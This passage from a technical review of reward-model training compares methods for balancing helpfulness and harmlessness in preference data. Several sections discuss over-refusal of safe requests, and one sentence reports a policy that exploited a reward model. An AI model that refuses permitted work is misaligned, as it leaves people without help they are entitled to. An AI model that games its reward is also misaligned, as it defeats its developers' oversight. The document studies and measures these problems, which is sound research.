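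The simpler version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats a response's utility as a random draw from the normal distribution they define. The loss when response a beats response b is

L = −log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the prediction falls to 64%. An ordinary reward model can respond to contradictory labels only by moving two scores closer together. This one can also widen the distributions and leave the means apart.

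The categorical version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1 instead of assuming a normal distribution. To compare two responses, it calculates how often a utility drawn for one would exceed a utility drawn for the other, counting ties as half. A response's distribution can therefore have two peaks, one at each end of the scale, which is what we would expect if the response does very well on one criterion and very badly on the other.

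Both versions provide a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² of 1 would mean that the prompt and response fully determine the utility. The lower the value, the more of the variation comes from something the model doesn't receive.

| Version | Helpful labels | Harmless labels | Both |
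|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowered r² in both versions, so the method detected the mixture without data on which criterion each comparison used. But the values are hard to interpret alone. In the categorical version, r² for the helpful labels was 0.63, not far above the 0.53 for the pooled labels in the other version. A developer who measured 0.53 on an unfamiliar dataset would need another dataset to compare it with to know whether that was low. The relabelled data also mixed the criteria more thoroughly than the released HH-RLHF does.

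The paper scores each response by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. The quantile is the value that a draw would fall below only 1% of the time, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal but also a higher variance. If the article had a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the refusal had a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, their low quantiles would be −1.33 and −0.66, so the refusal would score higher.

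The table compares this with ordinary pooled training, on the same adversarial prompts and helpful test pairs as before.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
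| Categorical, scored by the 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Within the categorical model, switching to the low quantile cut the preference for harmful responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on helpful pairs. The standard pooled model is a fairer comparison, since a developer would otherwise use it. That model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the categorical model using the low quantile, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points higher. When scored by their means, both new models favoured harmful responses more often than the standard one did, so the benefit comes entirely from the cautious scoring rule.

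The test used only 187 adversarial prompts, so 13.4% is 25 prompts. It also checks only one kind of mistake. The two criteria disagree as sharply about a refusal as about a harmful answer, so a cautious rule could either penalise or reward refusals of safe requests. The helpful test pairs provide little evidence of which it does, because only about 5% of the responses in HH-RLHF are refusals, and the paper reports no results for safe prompts that sound dangerous.

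In principle, cautious scoring would suit the earlier question about household chemicals. Full compliance has a utility of 0 under harmlessness, refusal has a utility of 0 under helpfulness, and the safe partial answer has a utility of at least 0.8 under both. A rule that judged each response by its worse criterion would choose the partial answer, which ordinary pooled training can never make score above both alternatives.

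However, this method still learns only from comparisons, which can't show that the partial answer is worth 0.8. The win rate for a single pair doesn't determine the spread either. If one response wins 60% of the time, a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits as well as a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. The model can tell these cases apart only by generalising from comparisons with other responses.

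The loss also treats the two utilities in a comparison as independent draws, although in HH-RLHF the same criterion applies to both responses. The model can't distinguish conflicting criteria from careless labelling, so the low quantile may penalise a harmless response because annotators were inconsistent about it.

### Keeping a set of reward functions

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) keep many complete reward functions instead of one distribution per response. They look for functions that are Pareto-optimal, which roughly means that no alternative satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more. A function that always followed helpfulness and one that always followed harmlessness would both qualify, because each satisfies comparisons that the other gets wrong.

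The method begins with a random population of candidate functions and selects among them as follows:

1. Put the training comparisons in random order.
2. Take the first comparison and discard every candidate that ranks it wrongly. If all the remaining candidates rank it wrongly, keep them all.
3. Continue through the comparisons until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out, then keep a survivor.
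4. Repeat with new random orders to fill the next population, add small random changes to its members, and start again.

When two comparisons contradict each other, whichever comes first in the order decides which candidates survive. Different orders therefore preserve functions with different priorities.

For language models, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied this only to the last layer of an already trained LLaMA-2-7B reward model, which took under an hour on one processor. They used the same adversarial prompts and helpful pairs as *Distributional Preference Learning*. When they scored each response by its average over the set of functions, the harmful response scored higher 17.6% of the time, and accuracy on helpful pairs was 66.1%. Scoring by the 10th percentile instead reduced these figures to 15.0% and 65.7%.

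With average scoring, this is clearly better than the standard pooled model's 25.1%, with a similar loss of helpfulness. With cautious scoring, the categorical model's 13.4% is slightly better than 15.0%, but the difference is only three prompts out of 187. Having many reward functions wasn't enough by itself. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tested a method that samples functions according to how well they fit the Bradley-Terry model, and with it the harmful response won 28.3% of the time. Cautious scoring lowered that only to 27.8% and reduced helpfulness accuracy to 50.4%.

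In a small artificial problem with two groups of annotators, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose a suitable function for each group from a set of complete functions, using labelled comparisons equal in number to 2% of the training set. If this worked on HH-RLHF, a developer could recover a harmlessness scorer from unmarked data with a few new labels. They didn't try this in their language-model experiment.

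The proof that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal assumes the labels have no noise. When labels are as noisy as those in HH-RLHF, a mislabeled comparison early in the order can eliminate a good candidate. Repeating the selection with the comparisons in many different orders should limit the damage.

### Changing which response wins

The methods so far take the labels as given. But much of the conflict in HH-RLHF comes from poor winning responses in its harmlessness comparisons. Another approach is to compare bare refusals with more useful safe responses when labeling the data.

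*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, uses such a standard. Its harmlessness part has 1,021 red-teaming prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features a good response should have, then scored responses from several models on a five-point scale. A flat refusal still ranks above instructions for disguising a murder, but when both responses are harmless, the better one ranks higher.

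In one comparison, a user asks how to find a former partner's new address and phone number. The losing response is a one-sentence refusal, while the winning one warns about privacy, asks the user to consider their motives, and suggests a lawyer or mutual friends if there is a legitimate reason, such as shared children. A reward model trained on pairs like this would learn to score a considerate reply above a flat refusal, which is close to the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted.

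The rule works only if people agree that both responses are harmless, and in this example they might not. The winning response mentions public records and private investigators, so a cautious worker in the red-teaming task might have marked it as more harmful, for the same reason as the answer about the empty house. In a sample of pairs, people agreed with GPT-4's harmlessness rankings 78% of the time, compared with 89% for similar pairs in RewardBench, most of which contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

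Reward models that can recognise a refusal may do badly on these finer distinctions. The 13-billion-parameter model that Ivison and colleagues trained on their mixture scored 85.9% on RewardBench's safety tests but only 54.5% on RMB's harmlessness pairs. It also scored only 56.2% on RMB's helpfulness pairs, so RMB may be hard for it in general.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a reward model can hardly be competitive at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness. They cite a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the ten best models. Selecting the best models can produce such a correlation by itself, because a model that is weak on one goal reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in their results, accuracy on helpfulness pairs correlates with accuracy on harmlessness pairs at about +0.7. GPT-4o, which compared responses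 directly instead of scoring them, was right about 81% of the time on each. Starling-RM-34B, an ordinary reward model, was right 77% and 80% of the time.

RMB tests reward models but doesn't train them. The most relevant experiment on how different labels affect training is in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset has two kinds of preference label for similar material. For dual labels, annotators rank two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For single labels, they weigh both and choose the better response overall.

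When annotators give a single label for each pair, they all answer the same question, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness. One reward model can learn from these labels in the usual way, because the annotators have already made the trade-off in each pair. But the labels don't show how much weight each annotator gave to safety, which may vary from person to person.

Ji and colleagues trained three assistants, Alpaca 1, 2 and 3, on each kind of label and on BeaverTails, an older dataset with dual labels. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat its starting version, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

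| Assistant | BeaverTails, dual labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, single labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, dual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Every assistant trained with single labels won more than 80% of the time on both criteria, so one reward model was enough to improve helpfulness and harmlessness together. Assistants trained with dual labels did better, by 3 to 6 points on helpfulness and up to 6 on harmlessness. But they were trained with two models and Safe RLHF, which limits harmfulness explicitly, rather than one reward model and ordinary reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from the labels.

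Single labels on the newer dataset also beat dual labels on BeaverTails in all six comparisons. The newer dataset has more varied prompts and 32% fewer garbled or unclear responses. Better data may therefore matter at least as much as separating the criteria, which fits Chehbouni and colleagues' criticism of the harmless split.

A cruder approach is to delete the labels that reward refusing, as Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) did in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*. They used a classifier to remove every pair whose winner was a refusal, and kept pairs in which a refusal lost. For the 10% of remaining pairs whose losing response was most clearly not a refusal, they added new pairs in which the same winner beat a refusal written by another model. They applied this to UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, after also filtering refusals from its instruction data.

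The resulting assistant refused 72% less often than one trained on the unfiltered data, without losing general ability. But the tests included plainly harmful prompts as well as safe ones that sound dangerous, and Ko and colleagues wanted fewer refusals of both. They wanted an assistant with no safety policy of its own, which developers could use to generate or judge training data under any policy they chose. Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, used this kind of model to answer harmful prompts, criticise the answers according to a list of principles, and revise them.

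The same filter would be a poor choice for a reward model meant to hold both criteria. In HH-RLHF, it would delete about 7,700 pairs, including many of the harmlessness comparisons with an acceptable winner, and keep those in which a garbled or harmful reply won. A developer would need to identify the safe requests first and apply the filter only to them. The over-refusal pairs in *Nemotron 3 Nano* follow this principle.

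A small number of new pairs might be enough. When the policy learned to exploit InternLM2's reward model, Cai and colleagues added between 20 and 100 comparisons in which the exploiting response lost, and found that this largely stopped the pattern. Over-refusal covers a much wider range of prompts than one exploit, so correcting it would probably take more pairs. Still, the result suggests that the choice of comparisons can matter more than their number.

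### Separate scores and a rule for combining them

One network can also produce several scores, each trained under its own criterion. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one output for each of ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. A larger language model rated every response in about 70,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF under each rule, so the criterion behind each rating was known.

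*ENCORE* combines the ten scores into one by giving each rule a fixed weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the scale. On HH-RLHF, rules with higher entropy were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.84. But a rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, although it couldn't distinguish any two responses. All ten rules concern safety, so the method doesn't address how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

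Safe RLHF gives up on a single model. It trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harmlessness rankings, and annotators also mark each response as harmful or harmless. For each response, the cost model's loss includes the term

−log σ(s × C(x, y)), where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one.

This pushes the cost C above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Zero has no special meaning in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but here it marks the boundary of acceptable behaviour. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of responses, zero matched the graders' own boundary between safe and unsafe.

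The policy then learns to maximise reward while keeping cost below a limit. Training maximises R − λC, where R is the reward, C is the cost, and λ rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is well below it. For the question about household chemicals, a refusal and a safe partial answer could both have costs below zero, and the reward model would then favour the partial answer. A pooled reward model has no threshold after which more caution stops raising the score.

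In exchange, the developer needs two rankings and a safety judgement for every pair, and has to train and run two models and choose a limit on cost. HH-RLHF doesn't have these labels, because each pair was compared on only one criterion. The cost model can also make the same mistake as a pooled reward model. If it gives an answer about killing a Python process a cost above zero, the policy will learn to refuse, however highly the reward model scores the answer.
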